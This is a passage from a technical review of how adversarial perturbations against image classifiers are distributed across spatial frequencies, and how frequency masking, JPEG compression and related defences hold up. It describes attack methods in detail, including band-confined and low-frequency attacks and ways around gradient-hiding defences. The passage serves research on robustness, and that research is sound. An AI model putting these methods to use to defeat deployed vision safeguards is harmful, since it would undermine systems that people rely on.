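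Matching human errors can conflict with being correct. In the example with 100 images, suppose the model learns to classify the 10 images that both it and the person got wrong. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but it now agrees with the person on only 70 images, while chance agreement is 0.74, so κ falls to about −0.15. A model that never erred would have an error consistency of 0 with any person who sometimes did. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible average on their benchmark is 0.674, and that a model could reach it only with an accuracy of 0.67.

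The best Gaussian blur lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to 0.72, the same as people's, and matching accuracies make a higher error consistency possible. Perhaps any filter that made the model equally inaccurate would have raised error consistency. A test with high-pass filters, which delete the coarse patterns, is evidence against this, because accuracy fell yet error consistency was low. But accuracy fell drastically, so the test doesn't show what a milder loss of coarse patterns would have done. A filter that removed some other band and lowered accuracy to 0.72 would be a better comparison.

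The researchers' explanation is that blur approximates human vision at short viewing times. The contrast sensitivity function describes how well people detect patterns at different levels of detail, and with only 200 milliseconds to look, people miss much of the finest detail. When Wolff and colleagues used an estimate of this function as the filter, error consistency was 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur. This result supports their explanation more strongly than the learned filter's 0.38 does, because they took the function from separate measurements of human vision but trained and evaluated the learned filter on the benchmark images.

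Blur made the model more human-like in the 2026 experiment, but Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that it widened the gap between networks and people. The 2018 experiment showed blurred images to both, so the people lost detail to the blur as well as to their own eyes. The 2026 experiment blurred only the model's images, so the blur stood in for the detail that people already lose.

Retraining on blurred images would work against this effect, because the network learns to compensate for blur, which changes its errors. Wolff and colleagues note that an earlier project with blur-trained networks achieved error consistencies well below 0.2. So although retraining helps to distinguish errors caused by missing evidence from those caused by unfamiliar images, it is the wrong choice if the aim is to reproduce human mistakes.

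### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 is a vision transformer. It cuts the image into square patches 14 pixels wide and compares every patch with every other. A convolutional network starts by comparing neighbouring pixels, so the two designs could plausibly depend on fine detail to different degrees.

The evidence so far doesn't show a clear difference between convolutional networks and transformers. Wolff and colleagues repeated their test with both types, using models from several groups, and low-pass filtering raised shape bias and error consistency for almost all of them. ResNet-101, a standard convolutional network, reached a shape bias of 0.8 with a blur of 3 pixels. The OpenCLIP models, which include one convolutional design, gained the most, especially those with patches of 14 pixels instead of 32. The researchers suggest that smaller patches may make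 a model rely more on fine texture.

These models differ in training data, size and training method as well as architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of patches or convolutions. It also measures how closely the models resemble people, not how much accuracy they lose to a mask. Finding out which design loses more would require training both on the same images and testing them on the same filtered images.

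### Choosing what to remove

Wang and colleagues argue formally that a filtered photograph can itself be an adversarial example. If a network classifies an image correctly but its low-pass version incorrectly, and the two differ by less than the perturbation budget, an attacker can submit the low-pass version. The network therefore cannot be both accurate and robust on that image. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel, the argument applies mainly to smooth pictures, because filtering a sharp edge changes nearby pixels by much more.

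A fixed filter is a crude attack, though, because it removes the same frequencies regardless of what the classifier relies on. AdvDrop, an attack that Duan and colleagues published in 2021, also discards DCT information from a clean image, but that information is selected to cause a misclassification.

The first-order prediction explains why deleting selected coefficients can lower the margin of the right answer much more than deleting a whole band. Some coefficients raise the margin and others lower it. Suppose a band has 10,000 coefficients that each contribute 0.001 or −0.001 at random. If a mask deletes the whole band, these contributions largely cancel, so the margin typically moves by about 0.1. If an attacker deletes only the roughly 5,000 positive ones, the margin falls by about 5.

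The attacker can also round coefficients, as JPEG does, instead of deleting them, and search for rounding steps, including steps for low-frequency coefficients, that lower the margin while keeping the picture close to the original. So a classifier that keeps its accuracy when a fixed mask deletes a band may still fail when an attacker removes a carefully chosen half of that band.

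## Measurements of where adversarial perturbations lie in the spectrum

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Shishira Maiya and colleagues (2021) dispute the view, held by many researchers, that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. If that view were generally true, a mask that deletes the finest patterns would delete most of an attack. Its support is that people rarely notice adversarial perturbations or very fine patterns, and that blur and JPEG compression stopped some early attacks. Maiya and colleagues call this reasoning a fallacy. Most of the early experiments used the 32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10, and they doubt that the same defences work on larger photographs.

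Other researchers, including Guo and colleagues in 2018, had built strong attacks from low frequencies alone. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) reviews both sets of findings and calls them contradictory. They conflict partly because the experiments measure different things.

### Energy, deletion and confined attacks

An experimenter can measure a perturbation's energy in each band by transforming the perturbation and summing its squared coefficients in that band. The experimenter can also delete one band from a finished perturbation, add the rest to the clean image and count the errors that remain. A confined attack instead computes a new perturbation from one band only.

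The first-order prediction shows how these measurements relate. As before, D is the DCT of the perturbation and G the DCT of the margin's gradient. For a band B,

energy in B = Σ D(u, v)²

margin regained by deleting B = −Σ G(u, v) D(u, v)

largest margin loss from a confined attack of L2 length ε = ε √(Σ G(u, v)²)

where each sum runs over the coefficients in B. Energy depends only on the perturbation, and the strength of a confined attack depends only on the model and the budget. The effect of deletion depends on both the perturbation and the model.

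If the gradient is constant and the budget limits the L2 norm, the perturbation that reduces the margin most is a multiple of −G. Each band's share of the perturbation's energy then equals its share of the margin loss. Under an L-infinity budget, the two shares can differ. In the earlier four-pixel example, the sign step turned a purely coarse gradient into a perturbation with 15% of its energy in the finest pattern. That 15% doesn't reduce the margin, because the gradient contains none of that pattern.

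Energy shares can also mislead when bands differ in size. The lower half of the frequency range along both axes contains only a quarter of the coefficients, so white noise has 75% of its energy outside that quarter. A perturbation with 60% of its energy outside it would be "mostly high-frequency", even though a larger share of its energy is at low frequencies than in white noise.

### Sharma and colleagues' four masks

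In 2019, Sharma and colleagues attacked ImageNet models with perturbations confined to particular DCT frequencies. Low-frequency attacks had already worked well, but that could have been because of the frequencies themselves or because the attacker had fewer coefficients to search. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared four masks that keep roughly equal numbers of coefficients, about 18.3% each with n = 128 on 299-pixel images.

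DCT_Low keeps the n by n square of coarsest patterns. DCT_High deletes a larger square in the same corner and keeps the L-shaped border around it. For the border to contain n² coefficients, its share r of the rows and columns must satisfy

1 − (1 − r)² = (n/299)²

which gives r = 9.6% when n is 128. DCT_Mid deletes equal numbers of coefficients from the coarse and fine ends, and DCT_Rand keeps rows and columns at random. The positions below follow from these rules.

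| Mask, with n = 128 | Coefficients kept | Position in the frequency range |
|---|---|---|
| DCT_Low | Both indices below 128 | Lowest 43% along both axes |
| DCT_Mid | Larger index from about 191 to 230 | 64% to 77% along at least one axis |
| DCT_High | Larger index above about 270 | Top 10% along at least one axis |
| DCT_Rand | About 29 random rows and 29 random columns | Anywhere |

The name DCT_Mid is a little misleading, since every coefficient the mask keeps is in the upper half of the range along at least one axis. None of the masks isolates the region between 43% and 64%.

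Sharma and colleagues used an iterative version of the Fast Gradient Sign Method that carries over gradients from earlier steps. They applied the mask at every step and again at the end, and tested each attack on 1,000 images. Untargeted attacks took one or ten steps with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and targeted attacks took ten steps with a limit of 32/255. The undefended model was NASNet, and the main defended model was an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet. They also placed the preprocessors of the four best defences from a 2017 competition in front of the defended model.

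DCT_Low beat the other three masks in every setting, so a smaller search space can't explain its success. Whether it also beat an unrestricted attack depended on the target. The unrestricted attack had a higher success rate against undefended NASNet. Against the adversarially trained model, DCT_Low did better with one step and in the targeted attack, and about as well with ten untargeted steps. It did much better than the unrestricted attack when the preprocessors were in place. Low-frequency perturbations also transferred better to defended models, but only in untargeted attacks, and they did not transfer better between undefended models.

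Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defended models were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as the undefended one. RBC Borealis, the laboratory behind the study, suggests in its summary that this is because ordinary attack algorithms almost always find high-frequency perturbations, so defences designed against those may not protect against low-frequency ones.

An unrestricted attack can choose any perturbation available to an attack restricted to low frequencies. If the restricted attack does better with the same budget, the unrestricted search must have missed a better solution. The spectrum of a standard attack therefore shows where that algorithm ends up, and equally harmful perturbations may exist at other frequencies.

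The low-frequency perturbations were also easier to see. At 16/255, those with n of 128 or less were perceptible, although they did not change what a person would say the picture showed. Sharma and colleagues report that the unrestricted perturbations were imperceptible even at 32/255. Maiya and colleagues report that people cannot see low-frequency perturbations on the larger image collections, but they used a budget of 4/255 for those, a quarter of Sharma and colleagues' smaller one. The two findings are compatible because low-frequency perturbations can also be invisible when the budget is small.

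On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to low frequencies weakened it. Against an adversarially trained network with a budget of 8/255, the unrestricted attack succeeded on 54.6% of images. The rate fell to 46.4% when the attack was restricted to the lowest-frequency 16 by 16 coefficients, a quarter of the total, and to 26.5% with the lowest 4 by 4. Without an attack, the network misclassified 12.9% of images. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference from ImageNet to CIFAR-10's small images, which lack a rich range of frequencies.

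### Attacks on narrow bands of ImageNet photographs

In a later experiment, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) divided the spectrum more finely. In *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, they confined attacks to rings in the Fourier spectrum of 224-pixel ImageNet images. A ring's radius is the number of full waves across the image, up to 112 along an axis and about 158 in the corners of the spectrum. MobileNetV1, a small convolutional network, classified 73.2% of the images correctly when they were clean and 0.1% under an unrestricted attack. The coefficient counts below are estimates from the area of each ring.

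| Band attacked, by radius | Approximate number of coefficients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 700 | 17.5% |
| 15–30 | 2,100 | 4.8% |
| 45–60 | 4,900 | 5.1% |
| 75–90 | 7,800 | 3.0% |
| 90–105 | 9,200 | 3.9% |
| 105–120 | 8,800 | 6.8% |
| 120–159 | 6,800 | 16.6% |

The attack nearly always succeeded in any band between 15 and 105. The coarsest band was about as vulnerable as the corners of the spectrum but has roughly a tenth as many coefficients, so the coarse patterns were much more useful to the attacker per coefficient.

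These attacks used the sign step, which spread some energy outside each band. Taking the sign of a sine wave, for example, gives a square wave, which has 81% of its energy at the original frequency and 19% at higher multiples. Some of the damage attributed to the coarsest band may therefore come from finer patterns, so Zhang and colleagues also built a version of the attack without the sign step.

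They also retrained the network on single bands and attacked it within the same band. Accuracy fell from 52.0% on clean images to 0.5% under attack when the network was trained on radii 0 to 10, and from 56.2% to 0.0% when it was trained on radii 90 to 105. A network that depends on coarse patterns is no safer, because an attacker can change those too.

### Deleting bands from a finished perturbation

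Deleting a frequency band from an attacked image removes part of the picture as well as part of the perturbation, which mixes the two effects. *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (Niu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by deleting bands from the perturbation alone. A defender couldn't do this without the clean image, but it is a better way to measure how much harm each band of the perturbation does.

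They attacked ResNet-152, a convolutional network, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps and keeps the result within the budget. They used a wavelet transform instead of a DCT to split the perturbation into a coarse band (LL) and three bands of fine detail: horizontal (LH), vertical (HL) and diagonal (HH). Each band contains a quarter of the coefficients, and the coarse band covers roughly the lower half of the frequency range along both axes. The table gives the network's accuracy after each deletion.

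| Bands deleted | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 18% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| LH | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| HL | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| HH | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| LL, LH and HL | 72% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The network's clean accuracy was 79%. Deleting the coarse band helped more than deleting any one fine band, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that perturbations harm accuracy through high-frequency noise. In the last row, the diagonal band, the finest of the four, did little harm by itself even at the largest budget.

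Deleting any single band restored few correct answers, but a band may still have done a lot of harm. Suppose an image has a margin of 1, and an attack's coarse patterns lower it by 2 and its fine patterns by 3, leaving −4. Deleting the fine part raises the margin to −1, and deleting the coarse part raises it to −2. The answer stays wrong either way because each part is enough to cause the error on its own.

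Niu and colleagues found the same surplus when they deleted random parts of a Fast Gradient Sign perturbation. At a budget of 8/255, removing 80% of the perturbation raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%. By the first-order prediction, the remaining fifth should lower the margin about as much as a complete perturbation with a budget of 1.6/255. In a separate test on 1,000 images, complete perturbations with budgets of 1/255 and 2/255 reduced accuracy to 16.4% and 11%. The 17% is close to that range, so the attacker did not need most of the perturbation.

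### The 2025 comparison of convolutional networks and transformers

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The convolutional networks included ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-28-10, VGG-16 and DenseNet. The transformers were ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B. The attacks were the Fast Gradient Sign Method, PGD and AutoAttack (a combination of several attacks) with a budget of 8/255, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a perturbation with a small L2 norm.

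One study passed clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images through a radial Fourier mask and gradually widened it to let in higher frequencies. When the mask let through only the lowest frequencies, accuracy was almost the same on clean and attacked images. As it widened, accuracy on clean images rose towards its normal level. On images attacked with PGD, the accuracy of the convolutional networks rose to a peak of around 40%, then fell to 0.0% as the mask let in the rest of the perturbation.

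For the transformers, a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points was already present at low frequencies and widened quickly. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks rely on middle and high frequencies against convolutional networks and on low and middle frequencies against transformers. They report the same pattern for all four attacks and all three image collections.

The position of the peak doesn't reliably show which frequencies do the most harm, because widening the mask restores image detail and perturbation together. Chen and colleagues therefore also combined the low-frequency part of an attacked image with the high-frequency part of the clean one, and the reverse. Since the Fourier transform is linear, each combination is the clean image plus one part of the perturbation, x + d_low or x + d_high. This is the same measurement as Niu and colleagues' deletion. On CIFAR-10, the middle and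 high frequencies did most of the damage to a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, while the low and middle frequencies did most of the damage to an adversarially trained one.

Chen and colleagues also compared the average spectra of clean and attacked images and found the greatest differences at high frequencies. However, they plotted the ratio of the two spectra, which exaggerates changes wherever the clean image has little energy. If a perturbation adds 10 to a low-frequency coefficient of 1,000 and 10 to a high-frequency coefficient of 10, the first grows by 1% and the second doubles, even though the perturbation is equally strong at both frequencies. The combined images are much better evidence than this ratio.

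### Differences between image collections

Maiya and colleagues argue that where perturbations lie in the spectrum depends on the dataset. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, and calculated the DCT of the gradient with respect to the perturbation during PGD attacks. The gradient was strongest at high frequencies for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but at low and middle frequencies for the Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet networks. The pattern was the same for a different architecture, VGG-16, and for attacks with an L2 budget.

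They then confined attacks to one of 64 frequencies at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks were more successful against the ordinary network, while low-frequency attacks were more successful against the adversarially trained one. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training made the networks more robust across the spectrum but did not reverse the trend in attack success from low to high frequencies.

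This is probably because the datasets differ in which frequencies help a network classify, and training does little to make a network sensitive to frequencies that don't help. When Maiya and colleagues randomly deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Even very high deletion rates in the highest quarter had little or no effect on accuracy for Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet.

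*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) had found a similar difference by measuring how much an image must be changed, within a narrow set of DCT frequencies, before a network classifies it differently. On ImageNet and the handwritten digits of MNIST, a small change at low frequencies was enough, while changes at high frequencies had little effect. On CIFAR-10, the required change was more even across the spectrum.

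Image size is a possible confounder, because shrinking a photograph moves its textures higher in the frequency range. To check this, Maiya and colleagues trained new networks on shrunken ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet photographs, and the behaviour was similar. So the small size of CIFAR-10 photographs doesn't seem to explain the result by itself.

The 2025 study confirms the CIFAR-10 findings, including the shift towards lower frequencies after adversarial training. Its results differ from those of Maiya and colleagues for convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet, where it again finds the harm at middle and high frequencies. The methods may explain the difference, since one study measures gradients and single-frequency attacks and the other filters complete attacks. Chen and colleagues didn't test full-size ImageNet photographs, so their results don't affect the older findings on those.

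### Why architecture matters

The difference Chen and colleagues found between convolutional networks and transformers also means that the dataset can't be the whole explanation. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) attributes part of the bias in convolutional networks to their small kernels. By the Fourier uncertainty principle, a narrow kernel must respond to a wide range of frequencies. For example, averaging 3 neighbouring pixels leaves a third of the strength of the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1, ...), while averaging 31 pixels leaves a thirty-first. Networks with small kernels are therefore more sensitive to fine patterns.

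To test this, they trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10. Perturbations against networks with small kernels had more high-frequency energy, especially in deeper networks. A locally connected network, which also processes small neighbourhoods but learns separate weights for each position, did not show the effect as strongly. The bias towards high frequencies therefore depends both on small kernels and on reusing them across the whole image.

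Ortega Caro and colleagues also hid a faint signal in the high frequencies of every training and test image that revealed the image's category. A linear convolutional network with small kernels and three hidden layers learned to use it and reached 98.5% accuracy. Fully connected and locally connected networks of the same depth reached only 41.2% and 54.7%. Linear networks scored about 41% without the signal. When the signal was in the low frequencies, all the networks scored 100%.

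The effect of architecture still depends on the images. On MNIST, which has no useful high-frequency information, the small-kernel networks did not develop the bias. Perturbations for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 had more low-frequency energy than those for a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy, though transformers with smaller patches had higher-frequency perturbations. The transformers were not generally harder to attack.

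*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2022) reports the same contrast on larger photographs. Its attack changes the phase of each Fourier wave, which shifts the wave's position without changing its strength. The distortion was mostly high-frequency for ResNet50 and mostly low-frequency for the transformers. Confining the attack to the highest-frequency band made it stronger against ResNet50 at the same image quality. Against the transformer ViT-B, the attack confined to that band was the weakest and the unrestricted attack was the strongest.

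The result for ResNet50 seems to conflict with *Hold me tight!*, which tested the same architecture on ImageNet and found it most sensitive to low frequencies. The strength of each wave in the original image limits how much a phase attack can change it, while an additive perturbation has no such limit. The experiments also divide the spectrum differently, so "high" may refer to different coefficients. The contrast between the two architectures is better established than exactly where the perturbations lie for either one, because three groups found the contrast with different attacks.

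Training can also make a transformer behave more like a convolutional network. Kim and colleagues found that the transformer DeiT-S, like the ResNets, was more vulnerable to ordinary pixel attacks than to phase attacks. They attribute this to its having been trained to imitate a convolutional network. A version trained without this imitation was more vulnerable to phase attacks than to pixel attacks, like the other transformers.

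### Adversarial training and the attacker's method

Adversarial training tends to move the remaining weakness towards low frequencies. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, cites several studies that found this, including the one by Yin and colleagues.

On ImageNet, however, Maiya and colleagues found that adversarial training also improved robustness at low frequencies, while Sharma and colleagues found that defended models were about as vulnerable there as the undefended one. The studies used different training methods, and Sharma and colleagues' perturbation budget was at least four times as large. Adversarial training can protect against low-frequency attacks, and networks that Maiya and colleagues trained directly on such attacks resisted them well.

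The frequencies used in adversarial training also affect clean accuracy. When Maiya and colleagues gave low frequencies more of the perturbation budget, the networks behaved most like those trained with standard adversarial training. Favouring high frequencies gave higher clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, but less robustness. On those two datasets, robustness evidently depends mainly on low frequencies.

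The attack method can change a perturbation's spectrum even if the model and images stay the same. An attack that adjusts pixels directly can add any pattern, but one that works through an image generator is limited to what the generator tends to produce. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches for changes to the compressed code that a generator uses to rebuild the image. Its perturbations had most of their energy near the lowest frequencies, while those from pixel attacks extended further up the spectrum. The spectrum also depends on whether one perturbation must work on many images. *It Is All About Data* cites a study in which successful perturbations of this kind, called universal perturbations, were mainly high-frequency.

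### Low-frequency attacks that depend on fine detail

The frequencies an attacker changes may not be the ones that finally produce the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs that a network could classify from coarse patterns alone, using the version of their attack that omits the sign step and stays within its frequency band. They then passed the attacked images through low-pass filters that let in progressively finer patterns. With only the coarse patterns, the network could still classify the images correctly, even after an attack on the lowest band. It misclassified them as the filters let in finer patterns, although the attack had not altered the finest ones.

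In the first-order prediction, this recovery comes from the image term, −g·x_high. The attack changes how the network responds to the real fine detail, which then counts against the right answer. It is unclear how often this happens, because Zhang and colleagues chose photographs with unusually reliable coarse patterns, and their narrowest filters may also have removed some of the perturbation. But when it does happen, a high-frequency mask can correct the answer without removing any of the perturbation, so a mask's success doesn't prove that the perturbation was high-frequency.

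## Tests of masking as a defence for classifiers

A perturbation's spectrum only roughly predicts whether a mask will defeat it, so researchers have also placed transforms in front of classifiers and measured the classifiers' accuracy. The defender transforms the image, deletes or rounds some of the coefficients, rebuilds the image and passes it to the network. If g is this preprocessing and h is the network, the defended system computes h(g(x)) instead of h(x). The defender may use an ordinary network or retrain it on images processed by g.

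The results depend heavily on what the attacker knows about g. In a gray-box test, the attacker usually has the network's weights but computes the perturbation on h alone, unaware that g will process the image. In a white-box test, the attacker computes the perturbation on the whole system, h(g(x)).

### JPEG as an early defence

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) noted that image collections such as ImageNet consist of JPEG files. They reasoned that a perturbation probably moves an image away from the pictures JPEG can produce, so compressing it again might bring it back. They attacked OverFeat, a convolutional network, with the Fast Gradient Sign Method on ImageNet photographs cropped to 221 pixels, then compressed the attacked images at quality 75.

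JPEG quality settings go up to 100. In the most common software, quality 50 uses the rounding steps in the standard's example tables, and quality 75 halves them. OverFeat classified 58% of the clean photographs correctly.

| Perturbation budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

At the smallest budget, compression recovered 25 of the 35 percentage points lost to the attack. At the largest, it recovered 8 of 49. JPEG's rounding probably explains the difference. At quality 75, it rounds coefficients below about 3 to zero, even for coarse patterns. The perturbation's typical brightness coefficient is at most 1 with the smallest budget but can reach 10 with the largest, so much more of the larger perturbation survives compression.

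Dziugaite and her co-authors also tested whether any noise of the same size would help. They took the pixel changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them at random and added them back. Accuracy at a budget of 1/255 fell from 23% to 7%. So compression worked because its changes were in a useful direction, as the first-order prediction requires. They didn't report accuracy on clean photographs after compression, but they found that the network's average confidence in its original answers fell.

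*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared JPEG with JPEG2000, a later format that uses wavelets instead of a block DCT. Both raised accuracy on images attacked with the Fast Gradient Sign Method and its iterative version, and JPEG2000 raised it more, especially at high compression. The paper attributes the gain mainly to the loss of high-frequency content.

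*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) later ran a larger test, putting five transforms, including JPEG at quality 75, in front of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Two of the others were total variation minimisation, which discards random pixels and fills them in as smoothly as possible, and image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs. The attacker used four methods and knew the network but not the transform. Without a transform, the network classified about 76% of clean images correctly. Under attack, accuracy was 40% to 60% with answers averaged over random crops, and 30% to 40% with total variation minimisation or quilting. The paper reports the JPEG results only as curves.

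*Shield* (2018), by Nilaksh Das and colleagues, built a defence around JPEG compression. It retrains several networks on images compressed at different levels and combines their predictions. It also compresses different regions of each incoming image at random quality levels, so that an attacker can't easily predict the result. Das and colleagues report that it eliminated up to 94% of black-box attacks and up to 98% of gray-box attacks on ImageNet. These percentages are not robust accuracy, which also counts as errors the images that the network misclassifies without an attack.

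### How much of the gain comes from retraining

A network retrained on compressed or blurred pictures loses less accuracy to the transform than an ordinary network does. Its weights also differ from those of the network on which the attacker computed the perturbation, and that difference alone can make the attack fail.

Guo, Rana and colleagues first retrained ResNet-50 on transformed images and tested it on adversarial images computed on the original network. Retraining made every transform a much better defence, and quilting stopped 80% to 90% of the attacks. They then computed new perturbations on the retrained networks, again assuming that the attacker did not know about the transform. JPEG was now a weak defence, while networks using the better transforms classified up to 50% of the attacked images correctly.

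Much of JPEG's apparent gain after retraining therefore came from testing one network with perturbations made for another. A deployed defence may well face such attacks, but the result is weak evidence of what the compression removed.

### A Fourier mask inside the network

Zhang, Jung and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components*, used a plain low-pass mask that keeps a central square of Fourier frequencies with radius r. Gradients pass through the mask exactly, so the defender can train it together with the network. They combined it with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network when its output differs between a clean image and its attacked version.

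The module was entered in a 2019 Alibaba competition with 110 product categories and 550 test images. Entrants faced black-box attacks. A wrong answer scored zero and a correct one scored the average L2 size of the perturbation the model withstood, so these figures aren't accuracies.

| ResNet-18 with | Competition score |
|---|---|
| Neither defence | 2.04 |
| Adversarial training | 9.99 |
| Fourier mask | 14.97 |
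| Both | 19.05 |
| Both, with several radii combined | 19.75 |

The last entry finished fifth, and the winner scored 20.13. The mask alone did better than adversarial training alone, and combining them scored higher than either, which suggests that they work in partly different ways.

Zhang, Jung and Liang found that the energy of the perturbations they measured was spread almost evenly over the spectrum, while the photographs' energy was concentrated at low frequencies. A mask that keeps half of the frequency range along each axis keeps a quarter of an evenly spread perturbation's energy, and so half of its L2 norm. An attacker who ignored the mask would need to start with twice the norm to have the same norm left after masking.

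That calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who avoids the deleted frequencies, and the competition's attackers couldn't see the model. This puts adversarial training at a disadvantage, because it prepares a network for attacks computed from its own weights. The comparison also doesn't include a network trained without the mask and then given one, so the 14.97 doesn't separate the effect of the filter from that of training with it.

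### Zeroing bands with a secret key

Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, tried to hide from the attacker which coefficients the classifier would use. They assume the attacker knows the general defence, the architecture and the training data, but not a secret key or the system's internal values. This is a more generous definition of "gray-box" than the one above.

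The system computes a DCT of the whole image and divides the coefficients into a low-frequency corner and three other sub-bands, for vertical, horizontal and diagonal detail. Each of three classifiers trains on images with one of these three sub-bands changed, and the system adds up their outputs. To change a sub-band, the system either sets its coefficients to zero or flips the signs of some of them according to the key. An earlier version scrambled the pixels instead.

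The researchers tested all three with Carlini-Wagner attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used three versions of the attack, which respectively limit the perturbation's L2 size, the largest pixel change and the number of changed pixels.

| Operation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0% |
| Zeroing sub-bands, three classifiers | 78.9% | 72.9% to 76.7% |
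| Flipping signs in sub-bands, three classifiers | 78.8% | 74.3% to 77.6% |
| Scrambling pixels, one classifier | 53.0% | 51.6% to 52.6% |

Zeroing seems to work extremely well, but probably not mainly because it deletes high frequencies. In the other rows, flipping the signs of coefficients and scrambling the pixels gave about as much protection relative to clean accuracy. Neither removes any of the perturbation's energy, since flipping a coefficient's sign leaves its size unchanged and scrambling keeps every pixel value. The attacks appear to have been aimed at the undefended classifier, and they hardly affected any classifier that had trained on different-looking inputs.

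Carlini-Wagner attacks are also easy to disrupt because they minimise the perturbation needed to cause an error. The attacked image therefore lies just across the boundary between two classes, and almost any processing can push it back.

The zeroing experiment used fixed sub-bands and did not use the secret key. Choosing randomly among these three sub-bands would still leave the low-frequency corner untouched in every classifier, so an attacker who didn't know the key could confine the perturbation to that corner, as Sharma and colleagues did.

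### Rounding steps chosen band by band

JPEG's rounding steps are designed for human vision, and a defender might do better with steps designed for a network. In *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021), Zhang and Gao compared 10,000 ImageNet photographs with the perturbations of their attacked versions. For each of the 64 coefficients in a block, they divided the standard deviation of the perturbation by that of the clean image. The higher the ratio, the stronger the attack is relative to the image at that frequency.

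They derived the step for the image's bands from the perturbation budget. If no pixel value in an 8 by 8 block changes by more than ε, the perturbation's length within the block is at most 8ε, so no coefficient can change by more than 8ε. A step of 16ε rounds a coefficient of 8ε to zero. With a budget of about 1/255, the step is 16. For the attack's bands, they searched for the best step and the best dividing line between the two groups of bands, while keeping the drop in clean accuracy to at most 1%. The best step was 50.

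The 16ε rule gives less protection than it appears to, because rounding acts on the image and the perturbation together. Suppose a clean coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples of the step q, and the attack adds p, which is smaller than q. The rounded value then changes by q with probability p/q, so the average change is p, the same as without rounding. Rounding reduces the perturbation on average only where clean coefficients cluster near a multiple of q, which in practice means near zero.

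Zhang and Gao also skipped JPEG's conversion to brightness and colour channels; the new steps worked badly when they kept it. On an Inception-v4 network without retraining, applying the new steps directly to the red, green and blue channels gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary JPEG and better protection against three of four attacks, the exception being the Fast Gradient Sign Method. This comparison isolates the effect of the transform, at least for an attacker who ignores it.

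In the full method, Zhang and Gao also fine-tuned copies of the network on images compressed at four quality levels, with Gaussian noise added, and averaged the copies' outputs with those of the original. They tested this on a ResNet-v2-50, with perturbations computed either on its original weights or on a larger ResNet. All the attacks below had a budget of 4/255.

| Test | No defence | JPEG, quality 75 | Full method |
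|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 65.4% | 60.5% | 66.5% |
| Fast Gradient Sign, gray-box | 14.4% | 29.4% | 43.1% |
| Iterative version, gray-box | 9.5% | 50.0% | 64.8% |
| Fast Gradient Sign, transfer | 34.6% | 40.1% | 50.7% |
| Iterative version, transfer | 54.7% | 56.2% | 66.7% |

The iterative attack damages the undefended network's accuracy more than the single-step attack does, but JPEG reverses more of that damage. Repeated small steps probably fit the perturbation closely to one set of weights and one exact input, so the perturbation stops working when either changes. JPEG improves accuracy very little against transfer attacks. With one newer transfer method at a perturbation budget of 2/255, JPEG lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 52.9%.

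Retraining on compressed, noisy images gave some robustness by itself. In a separate comparison of training methods, a network trained this way was 40% accurate under PGD with a budget of 2/255, close to the 43% reached by a fast form of adversarial training. So the rounding steps alone don't account for the results in the right-hand column.

### Attacks that account for the transform

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) raised the main objection to this line of defence in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A gradient-based attack can fail because no harmful perturbation exists within the budget, or because the defence hides the gradient that would lead to one. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, whose white-box security was claimed but not mathematically guaranteed. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the researchers developed ways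 around the effect.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can obfuscate gradients. It can shatter them by including a step without a usable derivative, such as JPEG's rounding. It can make them random. It can also pass an image through a network many times, which makes the gradients extremely large or small.

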